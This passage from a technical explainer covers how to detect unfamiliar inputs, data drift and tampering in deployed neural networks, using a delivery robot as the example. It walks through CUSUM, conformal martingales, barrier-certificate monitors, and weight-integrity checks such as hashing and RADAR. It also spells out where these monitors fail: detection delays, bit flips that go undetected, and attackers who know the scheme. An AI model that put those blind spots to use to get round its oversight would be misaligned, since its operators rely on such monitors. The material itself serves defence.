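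About 55% of the 655 images show a close relative of a known category, such as a different breed of dog. The robot doesn't need to tell breeds apart to avoid a dog. Its miss rate is therefore probably lower than 65%, but it is far higher than the 1.2% miss rate on plants.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match images to written labels. The builder can give such a network a list of things outside its normal categories, and the network can then reject an image that matches something on the list better than any normal category. With lists generated by a language model, the best network accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar images. When the researchers used the correct labels of the 655 images as the list, the same network accepted only 6%. The network could recognise the objects once somebody had named them, so the robot's builder would have to add "flooded pavement" to the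 list before the robot encountered a flood.

Detectors can perform worse on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) covers 264 settings in which networks predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had no labelled examples of unfamiliar data had a median AUROC within 0.01 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. Materials data differ greatly from street scenes, but the result is a reason not to assume that a score developed for image categories will work for a network that outputs quantities such as steering angles.

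### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think better scores will not fix this, because a builder wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, and the scores measure other things. Confidence measures how sure the network is about which familiar label to assign, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the input's features are. These scores often match whether the input comes from a different source, but when they don't, no choice of threshold will help.

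They make the same objection to models that estimate how probable an input is under the training data, p(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. In their example, normal data are numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar data have a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same probability, and so the same anomaly score, even though 2 is typical of the unfamiliar data and −2 almost never occurs in them. A detector that flagged large numbers would do better, but its designer would need to know beforehand that unfamiliar data tend to be larger.

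The usual remedies have the same limit. One is to add a category for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra category. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra category because they resemble cups, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Another remedy is to train the network to be uncertain about a broad set of images from outside the known categories. This improved detection on most of their tests of new categories, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions. The delivery robot would then make more mistakes in fog and rain. Larger networks with more training data do help, but only gradually.

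Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, responds to this argument in *Decodable but Not Detectable* and mostly supports it. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier given labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar data could use signals from the network to separate the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without those examples matched it. The signals contained the necessary information, but the detectors could not identify which part of it mattered. Balachandran also found that a bad test can make a detector look worse than it is. On a set of scanned documents, one detector scored 0.326, well below guessing, because the test counted memos as unfamiliar although the network had trained on memos. With memos removed from training, the score rose to 0.911.

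This suggests that if the robot's maker can foresee floods, it should collect flood images and train a small classifier on the network's features to recognise them. The maker should use general anomaly scores for events nobody foresaw, and shouldn't expect the flood classifier to help with those. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tests detectors that researchers had tuned on known sets of unfamiliar images. The tuning improved results on new images from the same sets, but not on a set left out of the tuning, because the detectors had learned to recognise particular datasets.

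The objection is weaker if the aim is to catch the network's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. At the kerb, the network gives pavement and road similar scores and may well choose wrongly, so an alarm is reasonable even though the input is familiar. The flood is a failure whether the aim is to detect errors or unfamiliar inputs, because the network is confident and wrong. Confidence is worth keeping as a check for ambiguous scenes because it takes little computation, but a high value should never be used to overrule another sensor.

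### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

An unfamiliar input does not always require the machine to respond. A person in a carnival costume and a hole in the pavement may both be unfamiliar, but only the hole calls for a new route. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that runs on a small drone and uses a fast anomaly score to detect unfamiliar inputs and a slower language model to judge whether they matter.

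An object detector first turns the camera image into a short description, such as a list of objects and where they lie. A small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar descriptions get similar lists. The drone compares the current embedding e_t with embeddings e_i stored from uneventful flights:

s = −max_i cos(e_i, e_t)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. If the closest stored description has a cosine of 0.95, the score is −0.95, whereas a closest match of 0.6 gives −0.6, a higher and therefore more anomalous score. In the experiments, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the stored observations would pass when each was compared with the others.

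When the score crosses the threshold, the drone sends the description to a large language model, which either lets it continue or picks one of several recovery plans, such as landing in a field. Meanwhile, the flight planner keeps every recovery plan feasible for as long as the answer might take, usually by slowing the drone down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for an escape route only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

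These figures show only that the drone could carry out the decision. Sinha and colleagues tested separately whether the decisions were right, using written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a recovery plan in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. In a driving simulator, the best version of the fast score detected 95% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of normal scenes, though it was given a perfect list of the objects present.

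The language model can cancel a false alarm, but it never receives a hazard that the fast score has missed. If the rates from the two tests applied to one machine, and the two stages made errors independently, the machine would respond to about 85% of hazards and 0.5% of normal scenes. It would raise far fewer false alarms than with the fast score alone, but miss three times as many hazards. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that would otherwise stop constantly, but may not be at a road crossing.

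The fast stage took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer. Over the network, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At walking pace, the delivery robot would travel 4 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 metres while waiting for GPT-4. Newer language models may be quicker and more accurate, but a robot that depends on a remote one still needs a safe way to wait and a plan for when the connection drops.

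The accuracy of the fast score also depends on the stored experience. Sinha and colleagues tried a version that compared images directly, without describing them in words. It flagged 5% of normal scenes when the stored images came from the same routes as the test, but 57% when they came only from routes on which no anomaly ever appeared, because it treated new surroundings as anomalies. A delivery robot with such a detector might raise false alarms for most of its first day in a new neighbourhood.

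### From separate photographs to a moving camera

Most benchmark images are separate photographs, and Rozumnyi and colleagues rely on this when they estimate their margin of error. If each of the 655 images is an independent draw, the measured miss rate should be within 3.9 percentage points of the true one. A robot that scores ten frames a second collects 655 frames in about a minute, but nearly all show the same stretch of pavement. If its network mistakes water for pavement in one frame, it will probably do so in the next fifty, so the robot has far fewer independent chances to detect the water than it has frames.

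False alarms cluster in the same way. The usual benchmark threshold rejects 5% of familiar images, or 1,800 frames an hour at ten frames a second. A mirrored shop front might keep the score high for the five seconds it is in view, and the next street might cause no alarms at all. If every cluster lasted five seconds, the robot would stop 36 times an hour, which is still far too often, so a working robot needs a much stricter threshold. Shorter clusters could mean several hundred stops an hour at the same 5% rate, so the benchmark figure alone isn't enough to predict how often the robot would stop.

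In a benchmark, the next image is the same whether or not the detector rejects the current one. But if a robot stops because its detector rejects the image of a mirror outside a shop, its camera stays pointed at the mirror. The detector's score then stays high, and the alarm won't clear until somebody moves the robot or its software lets it creep forward.

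## Recognising a lasting change in the data

A delivery robot stuck in front of a mirrored shop front for an hour can produce high anomaly scores the whole time, but retraining its network on that hour would mostly teach the network about that mirror. Retraining is worthwhile only if the new conditions last until the retrained network is deployed, and long enough to supply separate images for training and testing. A single odd input doesn't show that they will, so a decision to retrain usually requires signs of drift across many time windows and many streets.

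### What can change

Each input x has a right answer, or label, y. For the robot, x is a camera image and y is the correct steering and speed. Drift can change how often each input occurs, P(x); how often each right answer occurs, P(y); or how likely each answer is to be right for a given input, P(y | x).

| Type of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
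| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(x) | The right answer to each input, P(y given x) | Winter brings darker images |
| Label shift | The mix of right answers, P(y) | What the inputs for each answer look like, P(x given y) | Roadworks make "stop" the right command three times as often |
| Concept shift | The right answer to the same input, P(y given x) | Possibly the inputs | The council turns a strip of red paving into a cycle lane |

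Concept shift nearly always calls for new training, because the labels on the old examples are now wrong. The other two kinds of shift may be harmless. For example, a network that handles dark images well doesn't need retraining just because it receives more of them.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that real changes often fit neither of the first two definitions. In medical diagnosis, for example, a flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms. Podkopaev and Ramdas think an alarm should depend on whether the change makes the network perform worse, whatever its type.

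This table doesn't cover the tampered robot, because altering the network's weights changes neither the images nor the right answers. A detector that tracks the network's errors could still catch the tampering, but one that tracks camera images would not. That robot needs a rollback rather than retraining, so even a well-founded alarm calls for a diagnosis before anyone retrains the network.

### The CUSUM rule

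E. S. Page published the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up evidence that is too weak to act on in any single window. Let p₀ be the probability density of the scores in normal operation and p₁ their density after the change. The log-likelihood ratio log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) is positive when the score x is more likely after the change than in normal operation, and negative when it is less likely.

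A plain running total would work badly, because months of normal operation would push it far below zero and a real change would have to make up all that ground. Page's rule therefore never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)))

S is the largest total over all possible starting points for the change, or zero if none of these totals is positive. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

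Suppose the robot's maker rescales the anomaly scores so that normal windows follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wants to detect a rise in the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then

x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

so each window adds its score minus a half. In the ten windows below, the change happens after window 5.

| Window | Score x | x − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
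| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at window 10. The highest of the ten scores is only 2.1. Normal windows exceed that about 11 times in a working day of 600 windows, so a rule that judged each window alone could not use it as a trigger.

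A threshold of 4 is still too low for daily use. David Siegmund, a statistician, worked out an approximation for the average number of windows before S reaches h:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where b = h + 1.166

Here Δ is the average amount that each window adds to S. Before the change, Δ is −0.5, so the average wait for a false alarm is 2(e^b − b − 1). After the change, Δ is +0.5, so the average detection delay is 2(e^(−b) + b − 1).

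| Threshold h | Windows between false alarms | Working days between false alarms | Average delay in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| 7.94 | 18,000 | 30 | 16.2 |

Moving the threshold from 5 to 7.94 makes false alarms 19 times rarer and adds six minutes to the detection delay. The time until a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, but the delay grows only in proportion to it. Whether one false alarm per robot in 30 working days is acceptable depends on the consequences of each false alarm and on how rare real events are.

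The delay also depends on the size of the change. If the mean rises by only half a standard deviation, Δ is zero after the change, and the formula's limit gives a delay of b², or about 83 windows at the higher threshold. A rise of two standard deviations takes about six windows to detect.

These figures hold only if the windows are independent, but a robot's high scores cluster from minute to minute, much as they do from frame to frame. If the correlation between neighbouring windows is 0.5 and halves with each further window, the average gap between false alarms falls, by a rough calculation, from 18,000 windows to a few hundred at most. The maker can reduce the problem by subtracting the usual score for each street and hour before summing, and should also set the final threshold by running the rule on recordings of whole normal days.

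CUSUM also needs p₀ and p₁. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that in practice the form of the change is usually unknown. A maker can estimate p₀ from data collected on normal days, but has to guess p₁ because nobody has yet observed data from after the change.

### Tracking errors and comparing inputs

The simplest way to avoid guessing p₁ is to track how often the network is wrong. João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It computes the error rate p over the n labelled examples so far, along with its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores p and s from when p + s was lowest, and signals drift when the current p + s exceeds the stored p plus three times the stored s.

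Suppose the robot's network is wrong on 5% of its first 1,000 labelled windows, which puts the alarm level at 7.1%. If the error rate then jumps to 15%, and errors arrive at exactly that rate, DDM needs about 160 more labelled windows to raise an alarm. If the jump comes after 10,000 labelled windows, it needs about 450, because the longer record of low error dilutes the recent errors.

ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a variable-length window of recent results and splits it at many different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance should allow, it drops the older part and reports a change.

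Both methods depend on labels, which a running robot rarely gets. If an employee checks 20 windows a day, checking DDM's 160 windows takes eight working days. Both methods also track an average, which can hide a serious local failure. If the network starts to fail at one crossing that the robot passes once a day, the overall error rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Other tests compare the inputs and need no labels. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares a reference batch u from normal operation with a recent batch v. It uses a kernel k, a function that is close to 1 for two similar items and close to 0 for very different ones:

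MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(u, v)

The first two terms measure how similar the items are within each batch, and the last measures how similar they are across batches. With reference values of 0 and 1, recent values of 2 and 3, and the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the similarity within each batch is 0.607 and the average across batches is 0.222. MMD² is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77. Two batches from the same source would give about zero on average. To set the threshold, the builder shuffles the two batches together and splits them again many times, recording how large MMD² gets by chance.

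With a suitable kernel and enough data, MMD can detect any change in the distribution of the inputs, even one that leaves the average the same. But it misses the new cycle lane if the camera images look the same as before, and it raises an alarm in the first dark week of winter even if the network still performs well.

It also needs a lot of computation, since comparing one day of 600 windows with another takes about 720,000 kernel calculations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, review faster versions that use blocks, sliding windows or random approximations of the kernel. These run on a live stream, but their performance depends on settings such as the block size, which a builder has to choose before knowing how fast the change will be.

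Repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If the maker runs an MMD test every evening with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in 30 working days is about 79%. For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas warn against using one-off tests for continuous monitoring. The simplest correction for the number of tests makes each test so strict that it detects changes late.

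### Betting that the data have changed

Conformal test martingales solve the problem of repeated testing, and they don't require the builder to know the distribution of the data. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses them to decide when a prediction program needs retraining. The martingales test the null hypothesis that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

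The first step is to give each observation a score. Vovk and colleagues mostly use the signed error, which is the true value minus the predicted one. The second step turns the newest score α_n into a p-value by ranking it among all the scores so far:

p_n = (number of scores below α_n + θ × number equal to α_n) / n

The number θ is random between 0 and 1 and breaks ties. If 14 of the previous 19 scores are lower than the newest one and the other five are higher, p is (14 + θ)/20, between 0.70 and 0.75. As long as the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

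In the third step, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. At each observation the capital is multiplied by

f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is 1 for a bet on large p-values, −1 for a bet on small ones, and 0 for no bet. The factor averages 1 if the p-values are evenly spread, so the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. After a change, the p-values may bunch together. If the gambler bets on large values and the next five are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.85, the capital grows to 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.45 × 1.2 × 1.35, or about 4.3.

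Nobody knows beforehand whether the p-values will become large or small, so Vovk and colleagues divide the capital equally among the three bets. After each observation, they redistribute 1% of the capital evenly so that every bet keeps some.

The last step is to set the alarm threshold using Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the game is fair, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If a gambler stopped on reaching 100 and did so more than 1% of the time, their expected capital would exceed the 1 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. So if the alarm is set to go off at a capital of 100, the chance of it ever going off falsely is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often somebody checks the result. Statisticians call this guarantee *anytime-valid*.

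### The wine experiment

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of quality scores for 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. They trained programs to predict the scores of white wines, then switched the stream to reds. With a Random Forest, which averages many decision trees, the gambler's capital began to rise soon after the switch and reached about 10⁷⁰.

To measure the delay, they trained each program on 1,000 white wines, ran the detector on another 1,000 whites and then on 1,000 reds, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm, which is raised when the capital reaches 100.

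| Prediction program | Score | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Signed error | 55 |
| Small neural network | Size of the error | 88 |
| Random Forest | Signed error | 70 |
| Support vector regression | Signed error | 156 |
| Support vector regression | Size of the error | 720 |
| None | Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 |

In a separate comparison, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines, and its capital also grew fastest. This is useful because the alarm comes soonest where retraining is most urgent. Using only the size of the error slowed detection in every case, presumably because the errors on red wines tended to go in one direction, which the size leaves out. For support vector regression, more than a quarter of the runs went through all 1,000 red wines without an alarm.

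The quickest detector measured only how far each wine was from the nearest one in the training data. It doesn't need quality scores, but like MMD it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. The other detectors needed the true score of every wine immediately, and a delivery robot would rarely get such feedback so quickly. The switch from white to red was also sudden and complete, whereas a neighbourhood usually changes gradually.

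The robot's windows aren't exchangeable even when nothing is wrong, because morning scores cluster together. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. A batch could be the robot's whole working day, which would remove the pattern within the day but delay any alarm until the evening. A weekly pattern would need longer batches.

### Changes that come late

The gambler's capital shrinks during a long period without change. In simulations with no change, the median capital after a million observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. If the data changed at that point, the gambler would have to win back all the losses before an alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore also compute the factor by which the capital has grown since each earlier moment. Their version of CUSUM uses the largest of these factors, and their version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a rule from the 1960s,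 uses the sum. If either procedure raises an alarm when its value reaches c, the first false alarm in a stream that never changes comes after at least c observations on average.

They propose two retraining schedules on this basis. Under both, the owner divides the training data into three parts, runs three martingales, and retrains early if two of them reach a capital of 100. Under the variable schedule, the owner otherwise retrains when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts sums reach C, the intended lifespan of the network. Under the fixed schedule, the owner picks a retraining date in advance and brings it forward only on strong evidence, which for a lifespan of a million observations means two CUSUM values of at least 400,000. The total chance of an unnecessary early retraining is then at most 3%.

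The variable schedule is hard to plan around. In 100,000 simulations on data that never changed, with a target of a million observations, the average time to the alarm was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000 and another quarter after 1.56 million. With a target of 18,000 windows, a robot should average at least 30 working days between unnecessary retrainings, but with a similar spread, many of these retrainings would come in the first two weeks. A company that has to book people to label images may prefer the fixed schedule.

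Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that detection can still take a long time. In one of their examples, the basic martingale's delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change, so a robot that had run normally for 100 days would need at least about nine more to detect it. The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions are less affected, but in another example their delay still grows with the square root of the average time between false alarms. These delays can arise because the methods work like a gambler who, after betting through a long quiet period, may have most of the remaining money on the wrong bet when the change comes.

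One way to speed up the basic martingale is to start a new gambler at every observation, each with fresh capital spread over the possible bets, and combine their results. If the gamblers' weights add up to no more than 1, the method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If every gambler has a weight of 1, it limits how often false alarms occur on average. In simulations where the mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted version detected the change up to about 350 times faster than the basic martingale, and its advantage was greater when the change came later.

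They also show that the detection delay approaches ln(γ)/D as false alarms become rarer. Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the data differ before and after the change. For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so with γ at 18,000 the formula gives about 20 windows. The ordinary CUSUM rule takes 16, but its designer has to know the distributions before and after the change. A real robot would probably wait longer than 20 windows, because the formula leaves out the time needed to learn what the change looks like and the proof again assumes independent observations.

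### Ignoring harmless change

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly whether the network's error rate has risen by more than the owner is willing to tolerate. From labelled test data, they compute an upper bound U on the error rate before deployment. As labelled results arrive from the working machine, they compute a lower bound L on the error rate since deployment, and keep updating it. The alarm condition is

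L > U + tolerance

If the upper bound on the robot's initial error rate is 6% and its owner tolerates 5 points more, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on its error rate in operation exceeds 11%. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so constant checking doesn't add false alarms. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The data may keep drifting during operation, as long as the observations are independent. A dark winter should not trigger the alarm if it causes no extra errors.

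This method needs a lot of labelled data. If the true error rate after deployment is 20%, even a single check with Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general-purpose bound, would need about 230 labelled windows to raise the lower bound above 11%. Collecting them would take more than two working weeks at 20 labels a day. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds, which can shorten this time, and they allow the labels to arrive late or in batches.

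The test also averages errors over the whole time since deployment, so earlier data dilute a late change, as in DDM. If the network's error rate is 5% for 10,000 labelled windows and then rises to 20%, the average takes about another 6,700 windows to reach 11%. To detect changes that start late, Podkopaev and Ramdas run a separate test from each time point and take the first alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, whose expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses the average error since deployment as its measure of harm.

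*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts to a change in the inputs and raises an alarm only if adapting fails. It runs two martingales side by side, one of which tracks only the inputs. When that one detects a change, a small classifier learns to separate old inputs from new ones, and its output shows how much more common each kind of input has become. The main martingale, which scores the network's errors, then gives more weight to past examples of the kinds that are now common. If the robot works mostly in the dark, for instance, the method compares its new errors mainly with old errors from dark streets.

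| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, and the network can keep working |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of patients changed harmlessly after 500 of 3,000 observations. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. On photographs that the researchers gradually brightened, the weighted martingale raised an alarm at the most severe level but not for mild brightening.

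Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly WATCH and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method detect harmful concept shifts. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%, WATCH took between 116 and 190 observations on average across three datasets, and the older method took between 537 and 803. When both methods were allowed one false alarm every 20,000 observations on average, they were nearly equal on two of the datasets (102 for WATCH against 111, and 156 against 154), and WATCH was faster on the third (143 against 193). Most of WATCH's advantage therefore depends on which kind of guarantee the owner wants. The two methods also test for different things, and in principle a change that made the network's errors smaller could set off WATCH.

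The first four versions of the paper left a necessary condition out of its main theorem, and Prinster and colleagues have since found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem requires that, given which values occurred, each new observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues say the experiments are unaffected. But a robot's data from one minute depend heavily on the minute before, so the builder can't assume the guarantee holds for unshuffled windows.

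### Monitoring a safety certificate

For some machines, a monitor can use the same betting argument without labels or exchangeable data. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to barrier certificates in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B of the machine's state, such as its position and speed. It is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance that the machine ever leaves the safe region is at most the value of B at the start. In their simplest system, a point moves along a line, the safe region lies between −1 and 1, and B is the square of the position. A point that starts at 0.4 therefore has at most a 16% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

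When a neural network learns B from examples, the third condition may be false in places, or may stop being true when the machine or its surroundings change. The monitor therefore keeps a running measure of the evidence against this condition, and after each step multiplies it by 1 + λ × (change in B). The weight λ depends only on earlier steps, and grows when B has recently been rising. If the certificate is sound, the measure's expected value never increases. By Ville's inequality, if the alarm is raised when the measure reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm during one run is then at most α. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20.

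The builder can also vary the threshold during the run. A "patient" threshold starts high and falls to 1/α, which avoids early false alarms and keeps the guarantee. An "impatient" threshold starts lower, which catches faults sooner but weakens the guarantee. In a 400-step run with α at 5%, the impatient setting that Cao and colleagues chose raises the limit on the probability of a false alarm from 5% to 13.6%.

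They first tested two systems with sound certificates, the moving point and a simulated oscillator, from 1,000 starting states each. With the constant threshold, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for the point and zero for the oscillator, well within the 5% limit. They then invalidated the oscillator's certificate by adding noise from step 100, and tested a second oscillator whose learned certificate was wrong from the start.

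The last test used π0.5, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into commands for a robot arm. The arm performed three household tasks in a simulator with six injected faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The tests on the two oscillators used the patient threshold, and the test on the arm used the impatient one.

| System | Runs with an alarm | Runs leaving the safe region, no stop | Runs leaving it, with a stop at the alarm |
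|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with added noise | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with a wrong certificate | 47% | 43% | 23% |
| Robot arm with faults | 76% | 46% | 11% |

Nearly half of the noisy oscillator's runs raised an alarm, although it never left the safe region. The alarms were correct that the certificate, which is the proof of safety, no longer held. But a machine can stay safe after its proof lapses, as this one did, so an owner who cared only about accidents would count every one of these alarms as false.

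For the arm, stopping at the alarm with the impatient threshold cut the number of runs that left the safe region from 83 of 180 to 19. The number would have been 40 with the constant threshold and 65 with the patient one. The 30 runs without a fault raised no alarms, although the guarantee allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs with the impatient threshold and α at 10%. However, stopping did not help the faulty arm complete its tasks. It finished 12 without the monitor and 10 with it.

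The arm results may overstate how well the method works, because the certificate used 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the positions of the objects. A robot on a street would have to estimate these from its sensors. The guarantee also applies to each run separately. A delivery robot that makes 20 trips a day with α at 5% could average one false alarm a day without violating it. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 600 trips below 5%, the maker would have to raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 12,000, so each alarm would need more evidence.

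In several of the arm's tasks, a fault took the hand out of the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, just under two seconds, before the monitor had recorded enough rises in B to reach the threshold. Protecting against faults that act within a few steps requires a direct limit on position, speed or force.

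## Recognising a security breach

Winter and roadworks change a robot's data, but an intruder can choose a change that the robot's detectors are bad at noticing. For example, the tampered robot's altered weights leave no trace in its camera images. Security checks therefore look for signs of the intrusion itself, which vary with what the intruder accessed or altered.

| What the intruder touched | What the detector compares | What it can miss |
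|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The weights with a record of the approved copy | Bad weights that came from approved retraining |
| Sensor data | Measured motion with predicted motion | A slow false drift, or false readings in both |
| Software and network | Logins, programs and traffic with known attacks or normal use | An intruder with a valid password |
| A copy of the weights | Access records, since the machine itself hasn't changed | A theft that left no record |

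### Altered weights

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The manufacturer can compute the hash of the factory weights and sign it with a private key. The robot then recomputes the hash whenever it starts, and doesn't load the file if the hash differs from the signed one. This would have stopped the tampered robot before it left the depot. Unlike an anomaly score, a hash needs no threshold and causes almost no false alarms.

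An intruder who can reach the reference hash or the comparison program through the maintenance port can replace those too. Both belong in a part of the machine that only the manufacturer can modify, like the frozen controller in the patent from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries. The hash should also cover the network's operations and their order, because changing these leaves the weights and their checksum intact. *ShadowLogic* (2025) recommends hashing the whole computation graph for this reason.

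A machine that keeps learning is harder to check, since its weights change for legitimate reasons. Its controller can record a new hash after each round of training, but a match then shows only that the weights have not changed since that round. If the machine learned from poisoned data, the hash of its bad weights will still match.

A check at start-up also can't detect later changes to the copy in working memory. Radiation, ageing or an attacker can flip bits there. Random flips do little harm. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which 100 of them reduced a network's accuracy by less than 1%. In the paper's own tests, though, ten well-chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from about 70% to 0.18%.

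RADAR checks the weights each time the processor fetches them from main memory. It treats each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127, sorts the weights into groups, and adds up each group to get a sum M. From M it computes a signature of two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The chip keeps the correct signature of every group in protected memory. The most damaging flips usually hit a weight's top bit, which changes its value by 128. Suppose M is 300, so S_A is 1 and S_B is 0. One flip turns a weight of 5 into −123 and lowers M to 172, which changes S_B to 1. A second flip in the same direction lowers M to 44. This returns S_B to 0, but S_A is now 0 instead of 1, so the signature still doesn't match.

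Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and leave M at 300. To make such pairs hard to arrange, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before adding them. It also builds each group from weights that are stored far apart in memory.

Across 100 attacks of ten bit flips each on ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of about 9.5 flips per attack. One mismatch is enough to raise an alarm, so RADAR is much less likely to miss a whole attack than a single flip. In a simulated layer of 512 weights, divided into groups of 32, all ten random top-bit flips went undetected in about one in 100,000 trials.

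The flips that RADAR misses matter more for the repair. RADAR sets every weight in a mismatched group to zero, which works fairly well because most weights are already close to zero. After ten flips, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights, and to 60.7% with groups of 512. The paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 69%, which its results don't support. With groups of 512, RADAR added 1.8% to the running time and needed 5.6 kilobytes of protected memory. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to find errors in stored data, would have added about 10% and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

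A delivery robot that has lost several points of accuracy shouldn't finish its round, but it could use the patched network to clear a crossing before stopping to reload the factory weights. Li, Rakin and colleagues similarly present zeroing as an immediate measure for when halting or fetching a clean copy would take too long.

The figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know the secret key, can't reach the protected memory or the core of the operating system, and wants to do the most damage with the fewest flips. The two-bit signature is less reliable at detecting flips below the top bit, each of which does less damage. A third signature bit covers the next bit down but takes more storage.

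*LM-Fix* (2025) runs a fixed test input through a language model and compares the output with a stored one. It detects up to 99% of single bit flips and adds roughly 1% to 7.7% to the running time. A flip that doesn't affect the test output would presumably go undetected.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, restore flipped bits to their original values instead of zeroing them. They hide error-correcting data in the least important bits of layers that tolerate small changes, and use a secret key to spread concentrated damage thinly enough to correct. In one test, flipping 500 chosen bits cut ResNet-18's accuracy on small photographs to 10.1%, and the correction restored it to 94.9%. The checking circuit increased the chip's area by 0.41%.

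Their fault model assumes that errors occur only in the protected layers and never in the layers that hold the correcting data. Radiation can corrupt both, and an attacker who knows about the division has no reason to spare the correcting data. A machine with such a circuit should also report every repair it makes, because correcting the bits doesn't shut out an attacker who flipped them.

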